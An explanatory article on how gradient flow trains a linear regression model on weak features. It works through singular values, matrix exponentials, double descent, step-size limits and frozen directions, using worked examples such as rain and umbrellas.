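# How gradient flow trains a linear model on weak features: singular values, matrix exponentials and the order of learning

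## What is a weak feature, and what does gradient flow do to a linear model?

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of other numbers by multiplying each of them by a weight and adding up the results. A formula gives the weights that best fit a given set of data, but machine-learning engineers more often start from arbitrary weights and improve them in many small steps. This procedure, called gradient descent, also works for neural networks, for which nobody has such a formula. For a linear model, gradient descent is simple enough to solve exactly, so we can calculate the weights at any moment of training without running it. The solution shows that the model learns some patterns in the data almost at once, others only after a very long time, and some never.

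This makes linear regression useful for testing ideas about larger models. In *A Toy Model*, a chapter of lecture notes on how neural networks train, Grosse recommends checking whether any puzzling behaviour in a network also appears in linear regression, where many questions reduce to linear algebra. One such behaviour is double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) reproduced the rise and the final fall in a linear model with a great many weak features, which are inputs too unimportant individually for anyone to pick out deliberately.

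### A linear model and its training

A feature is one of the inputs that a model may use, such as the floor area of a flat when the model predicts its rent. The training data form a table, the data matrix X, with one row for each of n examples and one column for each of p features. A vector y holds the n target values, here the true rents. The model consists of p weights, w, and its predictions for the whole table are the product Xw. Training looks for weights that make the squared-error loss small:

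L(w) = ‖y − Xw‖² / 2n

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the loss is half the average squared error.

The slopes of this loss with respect to the weights are the entries of −Xᵀ(y − Xw)/n, where Xᵀ is the table X with its rows and columns swapped. The vector y − Xw contains the model's remaining errors, and multiplying it by Xᵀ measures how closely each feature aligns with them. To lower the loss, each step of gradient descent adds γXᵀ(y − Xw)/n to the weights, where the small number γ is the learning rate. A weight therefore increases when its feature tends to be large on examples where the model's prediction is too low.

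Suppose the table has two examples and two features, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and targets 3 and 0. The weights (2, −1) fit both examples perfectly. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.3, 0.15). The second weight has gone up, although it must end at −1. Because the features overlap in these data, each weight's movement depends on the other weight, so following the weights one at a time gives a confusing picture of what the model has learned.

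As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve. That limit is gradient flow, and it obeys the differential equation

dw/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xw)/n

where the training time t corresponds to the number of steps times the learning rate. Actual gradient descent stays near this curve while its steps are small. With steps that are too large it overshoots further each time and diverges, a danger that gradient flow does not have.

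X stays constant in this equation while w changes. The model is linear in its weights, but a feature may be a complicated function of some raw input, such as the square of the floor area or the output of a filter applied to an image. Someone has to supply the features before training begins, and the model learns only how much weight to give each one. A neural network with hidden layers can also alter its own features as it trains.

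### The linear algebra

The singular value decomposition describes as simply as possible how multiplying by a matrix moves points. Austin (2009) explains it in *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition* with grids drawn on the plane. A diagonal matrix can stretch the grid horizontally by a factor of 3 and leave heights unchanged. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) seems to distort the same grid in a more complicated way, but on a grid rotated by 45 degrees, it produces the same threefold stretch along one axis. It triples the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

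Austin then turns to a shear, which slides the top of a square sideways and is less obliging. No perpendicular grid keeps its directions under a shear. But a grid turned by about 58.28 degrees lands on another perpendicular grid, stretched by the golden ratio (about 1.618) one way and by its reciprocal (about 0.618) the other. Such a pair of grids exists for every matrix. In the plane, a circle of radius 1 becomes an ellipse, and the half-lengths of its axes are the singular values. In symbols,

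Xvᵢ = λᵢuᵢ

where the vectors vᵢ form the grid before the movement, the uᵢ form the grid after it, all have length 1, and λᵢ is the stretch.

In regression, X maps weights to predictions, so the singular value λᵢ is the distance that the predictions on the training examples move when the weights move one unit along the right singular vector vᵢ. Each vᵢ is a fixed combination of features, called a direction for short. When λᵢ is large, a small change in the weights along vᵢ makes a large difference to the loss, and gradient flow moves quickly. In the exact solution, the rate for each direction is sᵢ = λᵢ²/n. The small table above has a fast direction (1, 1) with rate 9/2 = 4.5 and a slow direction (1, −1) with rate 1/2. If a singular value is zero, moving the weights along its direction changes no predictions, so the direction is frozen, meaning that training doesn't move the weights along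 it.

Frozen directions also explain why regression needs a pseudoinverse. When X is square and has no zero singular values, its inverse gives the solution to Xw = y. Suppose instead that both rows of X are (1, 1), so the two features are identical, and the targets are 1 and 3. X then maps the whole plane onto a line and has singular values 2 and 0. No weights fit both targets. The best fit predicts 2 for each example, and any pair of weights that adds up to 2 achieves it. The pseudoinverse X† reverses the stretch along directions with non-zero singular values by replacing each of those values with its reciprocal, and it leaves the zeros as zeros. In this example, every entry of X† is ¼, and X†y gives the weights (1, 1). Grosse points out that the pseudoinverse always gives the shortest of the best-fitting weight vectors.

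The remaining tool is the matrix exponential. A single weight that obeys dw/dt = −sw shrinks like e^(−st). Gradient flow couples p weights together, and the matrix XᵀX/n takes the place of the number s. The solution keeps its form if one defines the exponential of a matrix A by the same series that works for numbers:

e^A = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. For the table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), XᵀX/n has rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5). After one unit of time, the exponential of minus this matrix has rows (0.31, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.31), numbers that one cannot get by exponentiating the four entries separately. Along the two directions it is much easier to read. It multiplies (1, 1) by e^(−4.5), about 0.011, and (1, −1) by e^(−0.5), about 0.607.

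Gradient descent with small steps shrinks the gaps by nearly the same factors. Each step multiplies the remaining gap along a direction by 1 − γs, which is nearly e^(−γs) when the learning rate γ is small. After a hundred steps with γ = 0.01, 0.010 of the gap remains in the fast direction and 0.606 in the slow one.

### The weak features model

Suppose that a target depends on d inputs, each an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is a weighted sum of all of them plus noise:

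y = w₁*x₁ + w₂*x₂ + … + w_d*x_d + σε

The stars mark the true weights, ε is another standard Gaussian draw, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The model gets p of the d inputs, chosen at random without regard to their true weights, and keeps the weights of the others at zero. The data matrix X contains only the p chosen columns.

The missing inputs still affect the target, but they are independent of the chosen ones, so the model cannot reconstruct their contribution, which acts exactly like additional noise. The variance of this noise is the sum of the squared true weights left out, on average a fraction 1 − p/d of the total. For one of their plots, Belkin and colleagues set d = 100, a total of 1 for the squared true weights, and a noise variance σ² of 0.04. A model with 20 of these inputs has an average effective noise variance of 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.84, which is 21 times the real noise variance.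 Each further input reduces this average but adds another weight to estimate from the same n examples. The test-risk formulas quantify this tradeoff.

The model began with a question about how large a regression should be. In *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (1983), Breiman and Freedman looked for the number of variables that minimises the squared prediction error, and found that it is a small fraction of the number of data points. According to Leeb's *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (2008), they treated nested models, in which variables are added in a predetermined order and each candidate contains all the variables of the one before. Their analysis also stopped at p = n, where the number of variables equals the number of data points. Leeb allowed for many more candidate models, but also kept each one smaller than the sample.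 By then, there was already a practical need to select from far more variables than data points. Leeb cites a classifier for breast cancer recurrence that used 70 genes, selected from about 25,000 with a sample of 78.

In a paper first posted in 2019, Belkin and colleagues let p exceed n. Once p reaches n, the interpolation threshold, the model can fit the training data exactly, including the noise. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data. They drew the inputs at random and used the weight vector given by the pseudoinverse. The expected error is infinite around the threshold and falls again beyond it. If the noise is weak enough, it is best to use every available input.

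This result depends heavily on choosing the inputs at random. Belkin and colleagues compared random choice with a "prescient" rule, which adds the inputs in order of true importance, and under that rule the best model had no more inputs than examples. Using every input is therefore a good policy for someone who does not know which ones matter. They suggest that image and speech recognition fit this description, with many individually weak signals, while in many scientific and medical applications researchers choose features because they understand the phenomenon.

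None of this work models training, because the pseudoinverse gives the final weights in one calculation. *Stochastic Gradient Flow Dynamics of Test Risk and its Exact Solution* (Veiga, Remizova and Macris, 2024) lets the weights follow gradient flow from a given starting point and calculates the expected error on new data at each moment. As training time goes to infinity, this result becomes that of Belkin and colleagues. The paper then adds a random term to imitate stochastic gradient descent, the common variant that computes each step from one example or a small batch.

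### What "weak" can mean

In this literature it is easy to run together several properties that have little to do with one another.

A feature can be weak because its true weight is small, which is closest to what Belkin and colleagues have in mind. They measure this by dividing the largest true weight by the length of the whole vector of true weights. The ratio lies between 1/√d, when all inputs matter equally, and 1, when only one matters. If the model gets a random 20 of 100 inputs and all matter equally, every draw captures exactly a fifth of the signal. If only one input matters, the model captures the whole signal in a fifth of the draws and none of it in the rest. The average is the same in both cases, and so is the average test error, which in this model depends on the true weights only through their total squared size. The exact formulas therefore don't require small weights, but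 small weights ensure that a single random draw comes out close to the average.

A feature can also be weak in that it varies little, which makes it slow to learn. Changing the unit of a distance from metres to kilometres divides its column in the table by 1,000. If the feature does not overlap with others, its rate falls by a factor of a million and it needs a weight 1,000 times larger. The feature is still just as useful for prediction. This is one reason why, as Grosse notes, practitioners normally rescale their inputs to unit variance before training.

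The same caution applies to directions with small singular values. Austin observes that large singular values typically show where the interesting information is, using the example of a noisy scan of a simple picture. Three singular values, from 14.15 down to 3.00, carry the picture, and the other twelve, none above 0.21, mostly reflect the scanner's imperfections. This works well for cleaning up images, but it is only a rule of thumb in regression, because the decomposition of X doesn't use the targets. In the two-feature example, the correct weights (2, −1) have a component of about 2.1 along the slow direction and only 0.7 along the fast one, so most of what the model has to learn lies along the slow direction.

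An input left out of the chosen subset differs from a weak feature because it has no column in X and therefore no rate of learning. Training longer will not help, even though the input may well have the largest true weight.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses similar language for another construction. It demonstrates double descent with a linear model on "weakly informative" features, each of which is the target plus independent noise. Averaging many of these features recovers the target. Because all the features share the target, their equal-weight combination is a direction with a large singular value. In the model of Belkin and colleagues, each input carries a separate piece of the target, so averaging some inputs cannot supply the piece that belongs to another.

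### Where the slow directions come from

Every input in the Gaussian model has variance 1, so none is inherently slow to learn. No combination of inputs stands out either, since rotating a set of independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance gives another such set. Conversely, *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026), which still uses the same kind of features in its proof of double descent, shows that if the entries are independent and rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged, they must be Gaussian with one common variance. The features are effectively white noise, so with unlimited examples XᵀX/n would become the identity matrix and all directions would have rate 1.

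In a finite sample, independent inputs usually look slightly correlated by chance. Suppose that two columns, each with an average square of 1, have a chance correlation r. The model then learns at rate 1 + r along the sum of the two features and 1 − r along their difference. When r is positive, the features tend to differ less across the examples, so the model learns more slowly how their difference affects the output. In the table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the correlation is 0.8, computed without subtracting the column means. For two independent inputs it is typically around 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 10,000, and correlations this small make almost no difference to training.

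With many features, the small correlations add up. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the non-zero rates for large random tables spread out between (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))². Veiga and colleagues ran simulations with n = 400 examples and d = 1,000 inputs. For n = 400, the law gives the following limits.

| Features used (p) | Slowest non-zero rate | Fastest rate | Frozen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
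| 100 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 225 | 0.06 | 3.06 | 0 |
| 400 | close to 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 500 |

The slowest directions train most slowly at the interpolation threshold, where p = n. When p exceeds n, the non-zero rates move away from zero again, and the weights do not change along the surplus directions, because 400 examples can determine at most 400 combinations of weights.

These directions are unrelated to the true weights. Veiga and colleagues use the fact that, for Gaussian tables, the right singular vectors point in completely random directions, independently of the singular values. With 100 features, a slow direction is a random mixture of all 100, and a new sample from the same source would produce a different mixture, so no particular feature in this model can be described as learned late. In practical data, the inputs usually differ in variance or are correlated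 in the population as well as in the sample. This produces slow directions that remain however many examples one collects, and the Gaussian model leaves them out.

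## How do singular values and matrix exponentials solve the training equation?

In the equation dw/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xw)/n, how fast each weight changes depends on the current values of the other weights, because the matrix XᵀX mixes them. The mixing disappears if we describe the weights by their components along the right singular vectors of X. Each component then has its own equation, which we can solve with basic calculus. Veiga and colleagues solve the weak features model this way, but the method works for any data matrix.

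### One equation for each direction

The singular value decomposition writes the data matrix as a product of three matrices:

X = UΛVᵀ

The columns of V are the p directions vᵢ. The columns of U are n vectors uᵢ, each with one entry per training example. Λ has the same shape as X, with the singular values λᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. U and V each have mutually perpendicular columns of length 1, so UᵀU and VᵀV are identity matrices.

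Put this product into the training equation and multiply out. UᵀU drops out, which leaves

dw/dt = −VΛᵀΛVᵀw/n + VΛᵀUᵀy/n

Now multiply both sides by Vᵀ from the left. VᵀV drops out too, and since V does not change during training, the left-hand side becomes the derivative of Vᵀw. Let a stand for Vᵀw. Its entry aᵢ = vᵢᵀw is the component of the weights along direction i, and the equation becomes

da/dt = −ΛᵀΛa/n + ΛᵀUᵀy/n

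The matrix ΛᵀΛ has entries only on its diagonal, so the row for aᵢ contains no other component:

daᵢ/dt = −(λᵢ²/n)aᵢ + (λᵢ/n)uᵢᵀy

If λᵢ is zero, both terms vanish and aᵢ keeps its initial value, which is why such a direction is frozen. Otherwise, we can take out the rate sᵢ = λᵢ²/n and write

daᵢ/dt = sᵢ(cᵢ − aᵢ), where cᵢ = uᵢᵀy/λᵢ

The component moves towards the value cᵢ at a speed proportional to the distance that remains. Coffee cools towards room temperature by the same law. The gap shrinks exponentially, so

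aᵢ(t) = cᵢ + e^(−sᵢt)(aᵢ(0) − cᵢ)

We can also think of this as a change of features, in which the columns of XV replace the columns of X. Each new feature is a fixed combination of the old ones, and the components aᵢ become the weights of an ordinary regression. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an online article about optimisation, calls these combinations "eigenfeatures". In its example, the original features are the powers 1, ξ, ξ² and so on of a single input ξ, and the eigenfeatures are new polynomials. Fitting the curve then splits into problems with one weight each, which we could solve separately and in any order.

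### Reassembling the weights

To return to the original weights, multiply by V. This gives w = Va, the sum of all the vectors aᵢvᵢ. The part that comes from the starting weights is

V diag(e^(−s₁t), …, e^(−s_p t)) Vᵀ w(0)

where "diag" stands for a matrix with the listed numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A frozen direction has rate 0 and contributes the number 1. The matrix in front of w(0) is a matrix exponential. To see this, note that XᵀX/n equals VSVᵀ, where S is the diagonal matrix of rates. Its square is VSVᵀVSVᵀ = VS²Vᵀ, and higher powers work in the same way. The whole exponential series therefore acts on the diagonal entries one at a time, and the matrix is e^(−XᵀXt/n).

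The targets contribute (1 − e^(−sᵢt))(uᵢᵀy/λᵢ)vᵢ for each direction that is not frozen. To calculate this, take the component of y along uᵢ, multiply it by 1 − e^(−sᵢt), divide by λᵢ and place the result along vᵢ. The matrix I − e^(−XXᵀt/n) does the multiplication for all components at once, because XXᵀ/n has the same non-zero rates as XᵀX/n but has the uᵢ as its directions. The pseudoinverse X† does the rest. The weights at time t are therefore

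w(t) = e^(−XᵀXt/n) w(0) + X†(I − e^(−XXᵀt/n)) y

To check the formula, first set t = 0. Both exponentials become identity matrices, the second term vanishes and w(0) remains. Then differentiate. As with numbers, the derivative of e^(−At) is −Ae^(−At), so

dw/dt = −(XᵀX/n)e^(−XᵀXt/n) w(0) + X†(XXᵀ/n)e^(−XXᵀt/n) y

Since X†XXᵀ = Xᵀ, the second term simplifies to Xᵀe^(−XXᵀt/n)y/n. The training equation requires all this to equal Xᵀ(y − Xw)/n. Inserting the formula for w(t) and using XᵀXX† = Xᵀ turns that expression into

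Xᵀy/n − (XᵀX/n)e^(−XᵀXt/n) w(0) − Xᵀ(I − e^(−XXᵀt/n))y/n

The two copies of Xᵀy/n cancel, and the remaining terms match. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* by Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) also proves the solution for zero starting weights using only differentiation.

A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, solves for the errors on the training examples instead of the weights. The errors y − Xw change at the rate −X(dw/dt) = −XXᵀ(y − Xw)/n, so at time t they equal e^(−XXᵀt/n) times the errors at the start. (The tutorial leaves the factor 1/n out of its loss, which only changes the unit of time.) The formula contains two exponentials of different sizes because the p-by-p one acts on weights and the n-by-n one acts on examples. Any part of the errors along a uᵢ with singular value zero never shrinks, because no choice of weights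 can fit it.

In *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) write the solution in terms of only XᵀX/n and Xᵀy/n. XᵀX/n contains the average product of every pair of features, and Xᵀy/n contains the average product of each feature with the target. Two datasets with the same averages therefore produce the same training run from the same starting weights, even if one has ten rows and the other ten thousand.

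The formula extends to models with several outputs, whose weights form a matrix. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) uses this version and calls it "a standard semigroup evolution". The term means that training for five units of time and then for three more gives the same weights as training for eight without a break, because the current weights determine all later ones.

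The equation can still be solved exactly with a penalty on large weights. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) includes such a penalty in a simplified model of how a language model learns to infer tasks from examples in its prompt. The penalty adds the same constant to every rate, so no direction has a rate of zero and an ordinary inverse can replace the pseudoinverse.

The solution requires XᵀX/n to stay constant during training. If the matrix A in a linear differential equation changes with time, At can be replaced by the integral of A over time if the matrices at different times commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference, but in general they do not. For such cases, Veiga and colleagues use a time-ordered exponential, an infinite series of nested integrals that Dyson introduced in quantum mechanics. In the linear model, it reduces to the ordinary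 matrix exponential.

### The fraction learned and the initial speed

When training starts from zero weights, the component along direction i is cᵢ(1 − e^(−sᵢt)). The factor 1 − e^(−sᵢt) is the fraction of the direction learned by time t. It depends on the training inputs through sᵢ but not on the targets. For example, changing the targets in a table of flats from rents to energy bills would not change when each direction is half learned.

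The initial speed, sᵢcᵢ, does depend on the targets. It equals vᵢᵀXᵀy/n, the average product of the target with the combination of features that vᵢ describes. A slow direction can therefore start out moving faster than a fast one if it has far enough to go. For example, the table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has rates of 4.5 and 0.5, and the weights (6, −5) fit the targets 7 and −4 exactly. Along the slow direction, the weights must travel 7.8 units and start at a speed of 3.9. Along the fast direction, they must travel only 0.7 units and start at 3.2. Yet by t = 0.5, training has covered 89% of the distance along the fast direction and only 22% along the slow one. RBC Borealis likewise explains that the time a model takes to converge depends on the eigenvalues, which correspond to the rates, and separately on the size of the initial error along each eigenvector.

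Learning along one direction does not have to finish before it starts along another, so Gidel and colleagues describe the linear model as learning its components simultaneously. "Order of learning" here means only that fast directions get close to their final values earlier.

With the original targets 3 and 0, the same table had a puzzling first step, in which the second weight rose although it must end at −1. The solution for that weight is

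w₂(t) = ½(1 − e^(−4.5t)) − 1.5(1 − e^(−0.5t))

The first term comes from the fast direction (1, 1), which raises both weights. The second comes from the slow direction (1, −1), which separates them. The fast term dominates at first, so the weight climbs to 0.16 at about t = 0.27. It then falls, passing zero at about t = 0.78 and approaching −1. The component along each direction moves steadily towards its final value, but a single weight combines these components, so it can rise and then fall.

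### Two features that usually agree

Suppose someone records on each of ten days whether it rained, whether people carried umbrellas and whether the street was wet, writing 1 for yes and −1 for no. Rain and umbrellas agree on nine of the days. The street was wet exactly when it rained, so the rain feature equals the target and the umbrella feature adds no information. The correct weights are 1 for rain and 0 for umbrellas.

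Each feature has an average square of 1, and the average product of the two is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The matrix XᵀX/n therefore has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Its directions are (1, 1)/√2, with rate 1.8, and (1, −1)/√2, with rate 0.2. The correct weights (1, 0) have a component of 1/√2 along both, so the model has equally far to go in each. Starting from zero, the components at time t are

a₁ = (1 − e^(−1.8t))/√2 and a₂ = (1 − e^(−0.2t))/√2

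The weight for rain is (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and the weight for umbrellas is (a₁ − a₂)/√2, which gives

w₁ = ½(2 − e^(−1.8t) − e^(−0.2t))

w₂ = ½(e^(−0.2t) − e^(−1.8t))

| Training time t | Weight for rain, w₁ | Weight for umbrellas, w₂ | Prediction for rain with umbrellas | Prediction for rain without umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.508 | 0.327 | 0.835 | 0.181 |
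| 1.37 | 0.578 | 0.338 | 0.916 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.723 | 0.272 | 0.995 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.932 | 0.068 | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| 20 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The correct prediction is 1 in each of the last two columns. Training has equally far to go along both directions, so these columns also give the fraction learned along the fast and slow directions.

At first, the weights rise at similar speeds, 1 and 0.8. The umbrella weight peaks at 0.338 when t = ln 9/1.6, or about 1.37. It then declines, halving about every 3.5 units of time once the fast exponential is negligible. The model therefore relies temporarily on a feature that has no bearing on the answer.

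The training equation for the umbrella weight shows why:

dw₂/dt = 0.8(1 − w₁) − w₂

While the rain weight w₁ is still small, much of the target remains unexplained, and umbrellas predict that remainder well. If the model used umbrellas alone, their best weight would be 0.8. As w₁ grows, rain accounts for more of the target, and the best umbrella weight falls to 0.8(1 − w₁). The actual umbrella weight peaks when it equals this falling value.

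The left singular vectors determine which days' errors shrink at each rate. The vector for the fast direction has entries of size ⅓ on the nine days of agreement and zero on the tenth, while the vector for the slow direction is nonzero only on the tenth. The errors on the nine days therefore shrink like e^(−1.8t), and the error on the tenth like e^(−0.2t). The rates differ by a factor of nine because nine examples contribute to the fast direction and only one to the slow direction.

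The problem is not visible in the training error, which is already low when the umbrella weight is largest, at t = 1.37. The average squared error over the ten days is 0.9e^(−3.6t) + 0.1e^(−0.4t), which falls from 1 to 0.064 by then. In a town where rain and umbrellas agree on only half of the days, the same weights would have an average squared error of 0.29.

The mistake is larger and lasts longer when the features agree more often. If they agree on 99 days out of 100, the rates are 1.98 and 0.02. The umbrella weight then peaks at 0.47 and takes until t = 100 to fall to 0.068, ten times as long as before. If the features always agree, the weights don't change along the slow direction, so both approach ½ and stay there.

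### Finite steps

Real training takes steps of a finite size γ. Ali and colleagues point out that gradient descent is then the forward Euler method, one of the most basic ways to solve a differential equation numerically. The method calculates the slope at the current point, follows it in a straight line for a time γ, then calculates the slope again. Each step multiplies the gap along direction i by 1 − γsᵢ, so after k steps the factor (1 − γsᵢ)ᵏ replaces e^(−sᵢt), with t = kγ.

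The gap shrinks only if 1 − γsᵢ lies between −1 and 1. As *Why Momentum Really Works* explains, this has to hold for every direction that is not frozen, so the largest rate sets the limit:

γ < 2/s_max

When γsᵢ is below 1, the component approaches its final value from one side. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots at every step but lands closer each time. Above 2, it oscillates with exponentially growing size, as *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) describes. One such direction makes the whole run diverge, even if all the others are converging. In the rain example, γ must stay below 2/1.8, or about 1.11. With γ = 1.2, each step multiplies the gap along the slow direction by 0.76, which shrinks it faster than any stable step size would. Along the fast direction, each step multiplies the gap by −1.16, and after 50 steps the gap is about 1,670 times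 its initial size.

Large steps can also change the order of learning without causing divergence. *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the step size that gives the fastest long-run convergence, 2/(s_min + s_max), where s_min is the smallest rate. In the rain example, this equals 1, and each step multiplies the two gaps by −0.8 and 0.8, so neither direction is learned ahead of the other. The umbrella weight, which rises and then falls smoothly under gradient flow, now takes the values 0.8, 0, 0.512, 0, 0.328 and so on. Directions with large singular values are therefore learned first only if the steps are fairly small.

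In the weak features model, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the largest rate, which sets the limit on the step size. With 400 examples, the step size must stay below about 0.89 for 100 features, 0.50 for 400 and 0.32 for 900. The limit keeps falling as features are added past the interpolation threshold, even though the slowest non-zero rate rises again.

For steps smaller than 1/s_max and zero starting weights, Ali and colleagues give a bound on the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow. At every step up to the K-th, the distance is at most

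γ‖Xᵀy‖/(2n) · (e^(Kγs_max) − 1)

This bound guarantees that the two paths converge as γ goes to zero with the total training time Kγ held fixed. For long runs with a given step size, though, it is far larger than the actual distance between them. In the rain example with γ = 0.1, ten steps lead to the weights (0.523, 0.340), while gradient flow reaches (0.508, 0.327) at t = 1. The distance is 0.020, and the bound is 0.32. After a hundred steps, the distance is down to 0.002, but the bound is up to 4.2 million.

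The bound grows because it comes from a general theorem of numerical analysis, which must also cover equations whose solutions drift apart. In linear regression, both paths approach the same final weights, and we can compare their factors directly. If γsᵢ is below 1, the factors (1 − γsᵢ)ᵏ and e^(−sᵢkγ) differ by at most γsᵢ/2 after any number of steps. When we multiply this limit by the distance |cᵢ| that each component has to travel and combine all directions, we get a bound of γ‖Xᵀy‖/(2n) at all times, which is the bound of Ali and colleagues without its exponential factor. In the rain example, it is 0.064.

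Stochastic gradient descent with a single example per step needs smaller steps than these. Valeyre (2026), in *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, solves the case in which the inputs are Gaussian and every step uses a fresh example. The rates sᵢ are then the population variances of the inputs along each direction, rather than those of a fixed table. The average gap still shrinks by the factor 1 − γsᵢ at each step, but individual runs scatter around this average, and the scatter can grow without limit even while the average converges. To prevent this, the step size must stay below a threshold between 2/(Σsᵢ + 2s_max) and 2/Σsᵢ, where Σsᵢ is the sum of all the rates.

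The sum makes a large difference when there are many weak features. For 100 independent inputs of variance 1, the threshold is 2/102, or about 0.02, compared with 2 for steps that average over the whole population. Using batches of B examples raises the threshold to 2B/(p + B + 1), which is 0.18 for batches of 10 and almost 1 for batches of 100. The number of inputs matters less if most of them vary little. When the variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, Valeyre finds a threshold of about 0.61 with 100 or more inputs.

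Even below the threshold, noise in the targets keeps the weights from settling completely. With small steps, the average squared error of each weight levels off at about γ/2 times the variance of the noise. Halving the step size halves this error but roughly doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same training time.

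## Where do the learned weights end up, and how long does it take?

In the solution for w(t), the training time t appears only inside two matrix exponentials, so the final weights depend on the limits of these matrices as t → ∞. The exponential e^(−XᵀXt/n) acts on the starting weights and multiplies their component along direction i by e^(−sᵢt). This factor shrinks to 0 if the rate sᵢ is positive and stays at 1 if the direction is frozen (sᵢ = 0). The matrix therefore approaches a projector P₀, which keeps a vector's components along the frozen directions and removes the rest.

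The exponential that acts on the targets, e^(−XXᵀt/n), also tends to a projector, onto the vectors uᵢ whose singular value is zero. The pseudoinverse X† maps those vectors to zero, so this term drops out. Veiga and colleagues thus arrive at the limit

w(t) → X†y + P₀w(0)

The first part depends only on the data. The second is whatever the starting weights contained along the frozen directions.

Suppose people in the rain example carried umbrellas on exactly the days when it rained. The two features are then identical, and any weights that add to 1 predict the wet street perfectly. All four entries of XᵀX/n are 1, and exp(−tXᵀX/n) tends to the matrix with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½) as t grows. Weights that start at zero end at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (0.3, −0.1), the projector keeps (0.2, −0.2), which is added to (0.5, 0.5), so they end at (0.7, 0.3).

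Both models fit the training days perfectly. On the first day with rain and no umbrellas, the correct prediction is 1, but the model that started from zero predicts 0 and the other predicts 0.4. A third model that started from (−0.1, 0.3) would end at (0.3, 0.7) and predict −0.4, which is closer to the value for a dry street than to the value for a wet one.

### The shortest solution and the true weights

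Gradient flow changes the weights at a rate of Xᵀ(y − Xw)/n, which is a weighted sum of the rows of X. A frozen direction is perpendicular to every row, so weights that start at zero never gain a component along it, and they end at X†y. Every other best-fitting weight vector equals X†y plus a frozen component, which is perpendicular to X†y and therefore makes the vector longer. Training from zero thus finds the shortest best-fitting vector. By the same argument, training from any other point ends at the best-fitting vector closest to that point.

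The shortest solution need not be the true one. If rain alone makes the street wet, the true weights are (1, 0), which have length 1, while the learned weights (0.5, 0.5) have length 0.71. The shortest solution also depends on the units. If we code umbrellas as 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, the best-fitting weights satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the shortest such pair is (0.2, 0.4). Umbrellas then account for four fifths of each prediction on the training data, and the model predicts −0.6 for rain without umbrellas.

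When the targets contain no noise, y = Xw*, and the limit takes a simple form:

w(t) − w* → P₀(w(0) − w*)

Training removes all of the initial error along directions with positive rates and none of it along frozen ones. In the weak features model, the frozen directions are random, so with n examples and p features, an average fraction 1 − n/p of the initial squared error remains. With 400 examples and 900 features, this fraction is 5/9. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) find the same fraction in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* for a linear model trained on noise-free Gaussian data.

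The starting weights therefore matter a great deal when features outnumber examples. Veiga and colleagues draw both the true weights and the starting weights as random vectors of length 1, and in their simulations the squared distance between the two is about 2.11. When the model uses 900 of the 1,000 inputs, the frozen directions alone leave an average squared error of 1.06 in the weights on those inputs, however long training lasts. Setting these weights to zero without training would give an error of 0.90, and training from zero would leave 0.50.

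Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the span of these directions the "frozen subspace" and conclude that large models need small initial weights. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same advice for a two-layer network, because small initial weights make the frozen part of the output negligible. But small initial weights remove only the error that comes from the initial weights themselves. The 0.50 in the example remains, because it comes from the part of the true weights that the 400 examples contain no information about.

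### How the slowest direction sets the pace

Along a direction with rate s, the gap shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) every 1/s units of time, a period called the direction's time constant. Closing 99% of the gap takes about 4.6 time constants. Fast directions finish first, so eventually only the slowest non-frozen direction is still changing, and the distance to the final weights shrinks like e^(−s_min t), where s_min is the smallest non-zero rate.

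For large random tables, s_min is the lower limit in the Marchenko–Pastur law. If α stands for the ratio p/n, the two limits are s₋ = (1 − √α)² and s₊ = (1 + √α)², and the law also gives the density of the rates between them:

ρ(s) = √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2παs)

The density times the width of a small interval is the fraction of the p rates in that interval. If α is greater than 1, the remaining rates, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the total, are exactly zero.

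The table below applies the law to 400 examples. The last column is for gradient descent with a step size of 1/s₊, which is half the largest stable step size.

| Features (p) | α | Slowest non-zero rate | Time constant | Steps to close 99% of the slowest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.086 | 12 | 150 |
| 360 | 0.9 | 0.0026 | 380 | 6,600 |
| 440 | 1.1 | 0.0024 | 420 | 8,100 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 3 | 90 |

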